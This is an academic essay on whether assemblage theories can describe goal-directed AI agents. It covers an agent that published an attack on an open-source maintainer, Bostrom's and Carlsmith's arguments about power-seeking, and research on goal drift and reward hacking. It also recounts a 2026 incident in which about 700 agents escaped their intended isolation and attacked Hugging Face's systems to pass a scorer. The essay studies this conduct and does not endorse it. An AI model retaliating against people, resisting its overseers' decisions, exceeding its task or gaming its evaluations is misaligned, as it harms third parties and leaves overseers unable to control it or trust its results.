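If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, nobody planned this post, and a new materialist can describe in some detail how it came about. The members of the assemblage include the model, the scheduled tasks that kept it checking for replies, a blog that the operator had told it to update often, his habit of letting it answer replies itself, and SOUL.md. That file said that the agent was a "scientific programming God" and that it should not stand down if it was right. It also said not to be nasty, but that instruction evidently didn't prevent the post. Each item suggests a possible change. For example, if the operator had read posts before publication, he could have stopped this one, whatever the file contained.

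The file may not have had a single author. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator does not know when the line about not standing down appeared. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, and others read like a model's prose. The AI Incident Database reproduces Shambaugh's conclusion that the operator probably wrote part of the file and the agent changed or added to the rest. A character that no person designed is easy for a new materialist to accept but hard for a constructivist who explains a machine by its designers' aims. A constructivist who studies how people received the machine would still have plenty of material to explain.

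People interpreted the attack in different ways, which Pinch and Bijker's concept of interpretative flexibility describes well. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than his account. On his own site, one commenter insisted that there was nobody there to argue with, while another called the agent a victim. In the comments on *Malicious AI*, a blog entry about the affair (Schneier, 2026), one reader argued that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. The next commenter thought the agent had independently decided to retaliate.

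These attributions also helped cause the event. The request failed because Shambaugh classed the contributor as an AI agent, and the attack was a complaint about that classification. A human beginner with the same code would at least have received advice, although the maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too unreliable to be worthwhile. In Timaite and Castelle's terms, the maintainers denied the agent an entitlement to contribute, which the agent then claimed in its post. A new materialist account that listed the servers and scheduled tasks but omitted the rule about who may contribute would miss one of the main causes. It could include the rule as another actant, but constructivists would know to look for it from the start.

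Neither account yet explains why the attack took the form it did. Shambaugh closed the request because the contributor was an AI agent, and the post argued that this reason was prejudice. To explain why the post addressed his reason, we have to assume that the agent processed the refusal as a message with a particular content. An actant that the refusal had affected only as a physical push would not have produced a reply to that reason.

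### The agent and the speed bump

If agency requires only making a difference, Latour's speed bump and MJ Rathbun are both actants, and the theory does not distinguish between them any further. But a speed bump does not respond to complaints, while MJ Rathbun's output depended on the wording of what it received. After the failed checks, it published a diagnosis of the error, and after the refusal, it published an argument against the refusal.

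A strong constructivist would say that the difference lies in how people treat the two things. If that were so, people could not be wrong about whether an AI agent was responsible for the attack. But in Shambaugh's 5 per cent case, where a person was only pretending to be an AI agent, everyone who attributed the attack to one was wrong about how the text came to exist, and no agreement among readers could change that.

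Shambaugh looked for this kind of evidence. According to the AI Incident Database, he and a reader reconstructed the agent's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. He also noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes and the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that different writers or programs produced them. Grint and Woolgar could rightly answer that such clues need interpreting too. Shambaugh himself discarded one clue, the hours at which the agent was busiest, because they seemed to reflect when American users were online. But discarding a clue for that reason only makes sense if there is a fact that it failed to reflect.

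Hayles's criterion, whether a thing interprets information, would separate the agent from the bump. The flexibility half of Timaite and Castelle's definition would too, although they put much more weight on accountability. They take from Kockelman the point that a language model has access to the surrounding words but hardly any access to the world those words refer to. They acknowledge that he was writing about models without external software. MJ Rathbun had such software, and the failed checks gave it information about the code that nearby text could not guarantee.

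It is harder to tell what the agent was trying to achieve. Shambaugh thinks it attacked him to shame him into accepting its code. It may instead have been acting out a character who doesn't stand down, whether or not this helped get the code accepted. The apology fits the second explanation slightly better, because an agent that only wanted its code accepted would have had little reason to stop pressing. But the apology may also have been a change of tactics, or a response to the operator, who told the agent to be more professional after it reported the bad reactions. One could test the two explanations by running the same agent again and offering to accept the code if it kept quiet.

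### Why people call it an agent

New materialism is least helpful for understanding the label "agent". If electricity, cables and cooling water are all agents or parts of agents, the theory can't explain why companies use the word for one product and not for the pump that cools it. Timaite and Castelle can at least begin to explain this. Researchers in the 1990s adopted the word partly because robots had to cope with changing surroundings, and partly because the early web gave people more information than they could handle, which made the idea of a software assistant attractive. Recent companies inherited the word and had commercial reasons to keep it.

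Posthumanists have their own explanation for the label. *Vectoral Agents* (Markelj and Celis Bueno, 2025) argues that courts, employers and elections continue to credit or blame individuals for outcomes that emerge from many human and technical forces. The essay is about people, but its argument extends easily to a program with a name, a blog and a file called its soul. The label would then be part of an old habit of attributing every action to a single actor. This seems plausible, but it is also very close to constructivism, since it explains the label by what institutions do and not by anything in matter.

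The Matplotlib case complicates the question of who gains from calling an AI agent autonomous. No company was selling MJ Rathbun, and its operator had the most to gain, because he could then present the attack as something that had also happened to him. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a bioethicist, calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". But Shambaugh also called the agent autonomous, starting with his first post, and the word did not serve his interests in the same way, since he wanted operators to be liable for what their agents do. Later evidence gave the word some support. The agent had been active for 59 hours continuously, and the operator said that he sent only replies of five to ten words.

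## Whether assemblage theories can represent one system pursuing a goal across contexts

MJ Rathbun may have attacked Scott Shambaugh to get its code accepted, or it may only have acted out a character who doesn't stand down. In the first case, it would have tried something else once the attack failed. Many arguments about the dangers of AI concern systems that keep pursuing a goal by other means in this way. A theory of assemblages might be able to describe such a system using its existing concepts, or it might need to take the idea of a goal from elsewhere.

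### What the risk argument needs

The argument usually starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even one as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But he also argues that some means are useful for nearly every goal, so an intelligent agent would usually have reasons to stay in existence, to keep others from altering its goals, and to acquire resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow takes Bostrom to mean that we should be less confident about what a superintelligence would want than about the means it would use.

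These means need not be urges. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do, but which people with very different aims do because not filing causes trouble. His thesis covers "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so it is mainly about what many different agents would have in common. It doesn't establish that any one agent keeps the same goal from one situation to the next, which Bostrom argues for separately. An agent that has a goal now has a reason to keep that goal, because its later self will then work towards it. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that takes on a new final goal to make its promises credible.

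Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more exact about which systems would be dangerous. He wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. The systems he has in mind meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
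- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what it could do with more power over people and its surroundings, and it uses that model when it plans.

Unlike a thermostat, the program AlphaGo makes plans, but it models only Go, the board game it plays. The theatre's agent also plans, and its language model has probably processed enough text to represent what a bank password is worth. But nothing in the agent's search for the double payment suggests that it used such knowledge to plan.

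Carlsmith also uses a power grid as an example, and it is useful to compare his with Bennett's. He imagines an AI that runs a grid for two towns, A and B. Its objectives are flawed, so in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. People in town B may suffer badly, but engineers can find and correct the fault. The AI would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it. Carlsmith contrasts this kind of AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

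Carlsmith presents the link between flawed objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false. For example, the grid AI might plan skilfully for town A without ever considering taking control of anything. He doubts this would be easy to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking an option that was useful according to its own model.

Carlsmith says he isn't assuming that a system's objectives are long-term or "constant across circumstances", or that the system plans all the time. On his account, a system could pursue one goal at a theatre and another at a hospital and still be dangerous in either place, as long as it planned for something that power would help it get and kept going when people tried to stop it.

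Carlsmith's risk argument requires a system to persist through obstacles by using other means to reach the same end. Persistence across settings would increase the risk, because separate runs in separate places could then contribute to one project, but the argument does not depend on it.

### A test for goals

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, or way of choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock has no aim, and it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm can count as an agent because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers cared less about cost.

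Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches its chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. If it heads left, the chance is 0.30.

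Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Heading right then succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. A clockwork mouse built to roll right would still roll right. If the experimenter instead kept the original q but made the ice slippery enough to lower p to 0.25, the real mouse would also switch. In general, right is the better choice when (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive, and left is better when it is negative.

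The mouse must have a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter moves it once, out of sight, any mouse will go the wrong way, so the error is not evidence about its goals. Kenton and colleagues therefore test whether a system adapts to changes it can learn about, for instance over many trials.

They can also distinguish an end from a means if we cut the link between the two and check whether the system still responds to changes in the means. With q at 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the expression above is zero whatever the value of p. A mouse that wants cheese then has no reason to respond to the ice. If it still does, it presumably cares where it stands for some other reason. Similarly, if the agent MJ Rathbun knew that public attacks had no influence on which code a project accepted, and it attacked the maintainer anyway, then getting the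 code accepted was probably not its goal.

By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a program by rewarding it. The training process is an agent by their definition, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally is not. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

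A speed bump alone fails the test, but the speed bump and the university together pass it, since the university would have tried something else if bumps had made drivers speed up. This result unexpectedly favors Latour, who attributed the action to that whole association. The test doesn't require an agent to be a single bounded object, so assemblage theorists have no reason to reject it from the outset.

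An AI agent is a less clear case. The weights of its language model don't change while it works, which makes it look like the finished program. But Kenton and colleagues observe that one can tell a human in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences, and one can tell an AI agent the same thing. If the manager wrote that the lighting supplier threw away letters and responded only to phone calls, the theatre's agent could prepare notes for a call. One could describe this as a new policy or as a single fixed policy that responds to instructions. The detour around the locked spreadsheet is weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fixed rule such as "if a file is locked, search the mailbox" would also have produced it.

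### The same blackout with and without an aim

An example with invented numbers shows how much the test adds to a simple count of successes. Suppose engineers simulate the grid around a city and record how often the city loses all its power. In some runs, lightning strikes the grid when it is lightly loaded, and in others when it is heavily loaded. In the rest, there is no lightning, the grid is lightly loaded, and a planning program controls a few circuit breakers. The program's objective, set for a security drill, is to black out the city.

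Failures usually reach the city through the lines along a lake shore. The engineers first leave this route open, then close it by reinforcing those lines so that they cannot fail. Finally, they undo the reinforcement and add a reserve plant that supplies the city whenever a line disconnects. Disconnecting a line now protects the city instead of cutting it off, and the program receives a description of this change.

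| Blackouts in 100 runs (invented figures) | Lakeshore route open | Lakeshore route closed | Disconnecting lines protects the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, lightly loaded grid | 60 | 12 | 2 |
| Lightning, heavily loaded grid | 95 | 93 | 4 |
| Program whose objective is a blackout | 90 | 84 | 81 |

Reaching the same end by another route is not enough to distinguish a goal from a mere tendency. When the engineers close the lakeshore route, the program still succeeds 93 per cent as often as before, while blackouts in the lightly loaded grid fall to a fifth of their earlier number. But in the heavily loaded grid, blackouts still happen 98 per cent as often, because almost any failure there leads to a general collapse.

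The last column distinguishes the heavily loaded grid from the program. The grid's relays disconnect lines at the same load as before, even though this now keeps the lights on. The program leaves the lines connected and finds another method that works. An engineer who knew only the first two columns might treat the two as the same kind of threat and not expect the reserve plant to solve the grid's problem while hardly affecting the program.

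### The argument against assemblage theories

A critic could use the example to argue that Bennett's theory has no room for a system like the program:

1. To call a system dangerous in this way is to say what it would do if things were different. It would reach the same end by other means, and perhaps in other settings.
2. For Bennett, an assemblage has a trajectory, which need not have an end.
3. An assemblage with different members is a different assemblage.
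4. So when circumstances change, her theory has neither a lasting system nor a lasting end to attribute to it, and it can't state the danger.

Bennett does not hold premise 3. She describes an assemblage as "an open whole" whose membership changes over time, and whose members change too. She adds that a member that has changed can form new relations and drift towards other allies. The North American grid can thus remain the same assemblage when a power plant closes. But Bennett gives no rule for how much can change before an assemblage becomes a different one. If the theatre's model is deployed in a hospital, with other instructions, tools and staff, her account doesn't settle whether anything other than the weights has continued.

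Premise 2 is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Bennett says that the destination of a trajectory may be obscure or absent, which allows for trajectories that do have one. A definition of "vehicle" that doesn't mention engines covers cars, but it doesn't help explain why a car can climb a hill and a sledge can't. Similarly, Bennett can say that the program in the drill has a trajectory towards a blackout, but the heavily loaded grid has one too, and the word "trajectory" doesn't explain why the two respond differently to the reserve plant.

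The critic could make a better argument from a different part of Bennett's definition. She holds that no member of an assemblage is competent enough to determine its direction consistently, but the risk argument is about a member that becomes competent enough. If an AI gained control of a grid, its crews and its budget, it could consistently direct the grouping, which by Bennett's definition would no longer be an assemblage. She could reply that this describes power-seeking well, since power-seeking turns an assemblage into something else. That description would be useful because it suggests watching for any member that collects the access and permissions of several others, though it wouldn't explain why that member was collecting them.

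### What Bennett, DeLanda and Hayles can reply

Bennett treats a human intention as one striving among many in an assemblage, and she could treat an AI's objective the same way. The objective's influence would then vary from case to case, which seems right. In the heavily loaded grid with the lakeshore route closed, lightning alone causes a blackout in 93 of 100 runs. A hostile program could add very little, so anyone who wanted to protect the city should reduce the load first. In the lightly loaded grid, lightning causes 12 blackouts and the program causes 84.

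But the figure of 84 depends on the objective in a way it doesn't depend on any one line or relay. If the engineers kept the same program, breakers and grid but changed the objective to keeping the lights on, the blackouts would mostly stop. Bennett's framework allows for this result, but one needs to know the objective to predict it.

Her concept of an "operator", taken from Deleuze, also comes close to the risk argument. An operator becomes decisive because of its location in an assemblage and the luck of being there at the right time. The brush fire in Ohio fits this well. A power-seeking system would rely less on luck, because it would act to get itself into the right place.

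Even so, Carlsmith agrees with Bennett that location matters. He considers the objection that most people don't seem especially hungry for power, and answers that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He writes that power-seeking arises from the interaction of an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances. An assemblage theorist can say a great deal about the circumstances, such as who left the cheque there. But the explanation also needs the person's objective, since something without objectives wouldn't pick up the cheque in the same circumstances.

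DeLanda has less difficulty with changes of setting than Bennett does. He holds that parts can be detached from one assemblage and used in another, so he can say that the theatre and the hospital use the same model. This explains how a system persists across settings but not how a goal does, since the theatre's two copies of the model have identical weights and opposed goals.

His attractors do provide a kind of end, since a system can approach the same state from many starting points. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar idea from Alex Flint, who defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. They object that this definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. The heavily loaded grid is another problem for both ideas. A blackout is an attractor for that grid, and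 few obstacles would prevent it, but no part of the grid would change its behaviour to bring the blackout about.

DeLanda's theory is more helpful when a whole has a goal that none of its parts has. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. If R is the reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the actor aims to maximize Y, and the critic aims to minimize (R − Y)², which means predicting accurately. The system they form seeks a high reward, though neither component has that aim.

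Kenton and colleagues show that one can accurately describe this system as two agents or, in less detail, as one. Describing the critic as the only agent is wrong because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. A safety analyst who relied on that description would miss the main thing the system does.

Carlsmith has a similar example, an automated chief executive made of separate modules. One module predicts a company's long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combined system is trying to increase the company's earnings, although no single module is. DeLanda can explain how such a goal arises, since he would count it as an emergent property of the whole. But someone who knows the goal can predict that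 the system will look for another profitable plan if the first one fails, even without knowing how many modules it has.

Bostrom goes furthest in detaching goals from things. He imagines advanced software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, and suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he thinks, we should then count "teleological threads", processes that share final values, instead of bodies or memories. Chalmers also uses the term "threads", but for threads of memory. By Bostrom's rule, every member of a grouping could change while the agent stayed the same. Assemblage theorists could use this rule to decide when an assemblage is still the same one, a question Bennett leaves open. But the assemblage's identity would then depend on its goal, so they would need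 an account of goals before they could use the rule.

Hayles comes closest to such an account. Her cognizers interpret information and select among options. That isn't enough by itself, since a protective relay also selects between staying connected and disconnecting. In the example, the relays make the same selections even after the reserve plant has reversed their effect. But Hayles also calls some technical systems end-directed, including the satellite docking system, whose plans can handle unexpected events. This is very close to what Carlsmith means by planning.

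So Hayles can state the risk claim, but she does it with her concept of purpose, not her concept of an assemblage. The concept of an assemblage is useful for finding the cause of a failure. If Carlsmith's grid AI stopped supplying town B, its objective might favour town A, or a faulty sensor might be reporting town B as fully supplied. To find out which, an engineer would have to trace how information passed between the cognizers. Replacing the sensor would solve the problem only in the second case.

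### Borrowed goals

Some critics doubt the risk argument for a different reason. They think AI agents get their goals only from the people who use them. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025), a survey of objections to the idea of an AI agent, reports the view that systems based on language models have no goal-directedness "independent of the prompts they receive". The theatre's agent looked for the double payment because the manager asked it to. If she had asked for a seating plan, it would have worked on that instead. On this view, no single system pursues a goal across contexts, because the goal changes with each user.

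The objection counts against the stronger form of the risk claim. One model can serve many people with opposed aims, and we can't infer from its skill at pursuing those aims that it has a further aim of its own. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a further aim, because he counts a system as a planner even if it has no objectives until someone gives it a task. A system can pursue an assigned goal past obstacles as persistently as one it acquired in some other way.

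A borrowed goal can also lead to behaviour that nobody requested. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in their environment. The hiders locked away ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could have used them to get over the walls. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple, that it isn't clear how much the players planned, and that the researchers did not try to discourage them from seizing things.

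Kenton and colleagues analyse a more ordinary case, in which a company wants its recommendation system to get clicks. The system might push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with other colleagues rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this may not work if developers train the model of the user on past clicks, because what the system recommends would still depend on how recommendations change people's opinions. The company gave the system the goal of getting clicks but didn't ask it to influence opinions.

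Much depends on which goal the system borrows. Suppose that while the agent is still working, the theatre's manager decides to let the lighting supplier keep the extra payment as credit. If the agent's goal is to recover the money, her decision is an obstacle, and a much more capable agent with that goal would have a reason to finish before she could tell it. If its goal is to do what she wants, her decision is new information, and it will stop. Carlsmith mentions the researcher Paul Christiano's term for this second kind of goal, "intent alignment", meaning that a system acts on its best hypothesis about what a person wants.

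An agent of this kind can be hard to tell apart from its user. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a model of a human and a robot that share one goal, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a fault to correct in later work. People who think that AI agents merely borrow their users' goals might consider it the right answer, because they see the manager and the program as parts of a single pursuit of one goal. Their view would be easier to judge if the manager changed her mind. If the program then kept pursuing the original goal, it would be misleading to call that goal hers.

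### Whether the single agent is the wrong model

Gardner and Baulin argue more fundamentally that researchers should not think about AI in terms of separate agents at all. They reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far are arguably only living things. They call systems built on language models merely "agentic", meaning that they give an impression of pursuing goals. Computers run these systems by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and Gardner and Baulin regard words like "belief" and "goal" as interpretations of this arithmetic that add no mathematical detail and may hide how the systems work. They suggest studying the dynamics of whole systems, learned models of the world, and the physical properties of the materials that do the computing.

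They also complain that definitions of an agent are vague and hard to measure, and that some admit thermostats or even soap bubbles. This is true of many definitions, but much less so of the one Kenton and colleagues propose, which excludes a thermostat on its own and specifies which experiments to run.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the results of those experiments depend on what someone chooses to measure. If an engineer in the blackout example recorded the state of every line but not whether the city had power, the program would seem to be aiming at disconnected lines. Barad would expect this, because in Barad's account each apparatus draws its own boundaries. But the engineer could discover the mistake by also recording the city's supply and adding the reserve plant. The choice of variables limits which goals one can find, and the experiment then determines which of them the system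 has.

Glosses can contain real information. The theatre's two copies do the same kind of arithmetic with the same weights, but anyone who knows their goals can predict which of them will reverse tonight's discount without doing that arithmetic. Carlsmith claims only that a planner comes close enough to planning for predictions of this kind to succeed, not that it contains any particular algorithm. He also says that confusion about such concepts is one of the most likely ways arguments like his might mislead, so he would presumably accept part of the criticism.

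Some of Gardner and Baulin's evidence concerns how to build AI, not how to describe it. They report that active inference, a framework in which designers write an agent's beliefs and preferences into its model of the world, can use more computing power than methods that learn directly what to do. That is a reason not to build systems out of explicit beliefs and preferences, but a system built without them could still pass the test in *Discovering Agents*. Carlsmith also thinks that planning might emerge in systems that developers trained for something else.

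Gardner and Baulin are most persuasive when they question whether intelligence comes in separate units with clear borders. If it doesn't, safety researchers who examine one model or one named assistant at a time could miss a goal that belongs to several components together, as with the actor and the critic. The risk argument can still hold without such units, because it requires only that something, at some level of description, would change its means to reach its end. That something could be a model, a set of modules or a group of copies. Whether existing AI agents keep pursuing their goals in this way has to be measured. Some dangers, such as the blackout in the heavily loaded grid, involve no goal at any level, and Bennett's vocabulary is adequate for those even though it leaves goals out.

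## What tests and incidents show about the unity of AI agents' goals

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have measured how far AI agents keep to a goal. If an agent is a single goal-directed system, it should use the abilities it has, resist distraction and fail in consistent ways. If it is more like one of Bennett's assemblages, its direction should change with the text, tools and other agents around it. The results are mixed, and most concern one task at a time. Two cybersecurity tests that went wrong in July 2026, one involving more than a thousand agents, are also relevant.

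### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. Let R be a model's average result on a task, R₀ the average result of acting at random, and R\* the average result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Then

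GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

so a model scores 1 if it does the best it can, even if its best is poor.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm. With five blocks, the tower averages 15 cm if the two are picked at random and 17.5 cm if they are the two tallest. Suppose a model would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

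Everitt and colleagues estimated R\* by testing each ability separately. In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on two tasks their shortfall was small enough that it may be due to chance. Models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. They measured a block more often when they only had to report its height than when measuring was the first step in building a tower. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

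Everitt and colleagues also found that a model's goal-directedness, meaning the share of its ability that it applied to a task, was fairly consistent from task to task. The researchers supplied the goal each time, so this consistency is not evidence that the model has a lasting goal of its own.

The study probably makes the weaker models look slightly better than they are, because it left out runs that didn't finish within about a hundred steps, and in some of those the model may have lost track of its task. It also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), first tested what an agent could do and then altered its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach one goal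 in order to reach another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The agent's direction therefore depended partly on incidental features of its surroundings, as an assemblage theorist would expect, although not every change disrupted it.

### Whether the goal lasts

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from the goal in its original instructions. They compared agents with a neutral baseline in two situations, one where the environment contained competing goals and one where the agent had first pursued a different goal as a means to its own.

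All the agents drifted from their goals more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when someone pressed them to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Arike and colleagues investigated the mechanism and found that agents became more prone to matching patterns as the text in front of them grew longer. Suppose the theatre's manager tells the accounts copy to offer discounts for a month to attract members, and then to go back to keeping the average price above £20. By the end of the month, the copy's notes file contains thirty entries about discounts and one old instruction about £20. An agent that continues the pattern will keep offering discounts after the month ends.

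*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that reused their code, concludes in its subtitle that "contextual pressure can undermine agentic goals". Drift counts against the idea that writing down an agent's goal fixes it, but it doesn't show that the agent has no goal at any given moment. If the booking system refused its discount, the drifting accounts copy might still find another way to offer it, and so pass the counterfactual test for a goal that nobody currently wants it to have.

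Time horizons seem to suggest the opposite. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a software agent succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two most goal-directed models in the tower-building study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

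An agent can't do two days of a programmer's work without keeping to the task through many errors and dead ends, so these figures are good evidence that agents pursue a goal steadily within a task. They don't show that a goal persists across tasks, because METR sets the goal afresh each time and calculates the horizon from many separate runs, and the agent doesn't have to remember or care about one run during another. An agent that wanted something of its own in every run could have the same 16-hour horizon as one that wanted only to follow its latest instructions. The horizon is also weak evidence about drift, since an agent can succeed at a long task without anyone trying to talk it out of the goal.

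### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

If agents have aims of their own, their preferences might show them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) examined the choices that language models say they would make across many scenarios, and asked whether a single utility function could represent them. A utility function gives every outcome a number so that the model prefers whichever outcome has the higher one. No such function exists if a model prefers a concert to a play, a play to a film and a film to a concert, because the concert would need a higher number than itself. Mazeika and colleagues report that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and describe emergent value systems that developers did not program.

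Coherent preferences are weaker evidence of unified goals than they may seem. A printed price list ranks its items without any circularity, but it doesn't pursue anything. The study also measured stated preferences, and a model that says it would choose a concert may do nothing to bring one about. A trained character could answer consistently for the same reason an actor in a role does. Mazeika and colleagues' findings do make it harder to believe that models merely repeat opinions picked up at random, because such opinions would contain more circular preferences.

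Errors give a different picture. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They put the same questions at least 30 times to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They then split the error into bias, which is the part that repeats, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

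error = bias² + variance

Their "error-incoherence" is variance divided by error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Incoherence can be misleading. Suppose a programming problem has one automatic check, which a model's code passes in a share p of its attempts. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. A model that passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, while one that always fails has an incoherence of 0. A high value therefore means that the errors a model still makes are hard to predict, not that it behaves erratically most of the time.

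Hägele and colleagues' main result, that incoherence rises the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes, doesn't seem to be a product of this arithmetic. When they divided the attempts at each science question and each programming problem into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, even though the two halves scored about the same. Model size had less regular effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. This may be why the findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, since choosing between two described outcomes is probably more like answering an easy question than doing a long programming job.

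Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The second conclusion needs care, because they measure how consistent outcomes are relative to a correct answer. An agent determined to pass a test by any means might cheat differently on each of 30 attempts, and its answers could then vary as much as those of an agent with no aim. One would have to know what the attempts were for to see their common aim. Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more important to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

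### The Hugging Face incident

Reward hacking was central to the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, where each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, though nobody intended it to be. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

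On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board by 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. About 95 per cent of these ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), exists only inside the company. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

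METR thinks that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Two of its researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve. They kept going because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed with what they already had. In late July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and that they may not even have considered this cheating. But in the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task.

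The agents' false belief helps to identify their goal. Agents that wanted only the answers would have had little reason to continue after the first night, whereas agents that wanted a passing score would have had a reason to continue for as long as they expected the check. This resembles the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues propose, except that nobody told the agents the truth to see whether they would stop. One of the main organisers on the board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. However, that organiser's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

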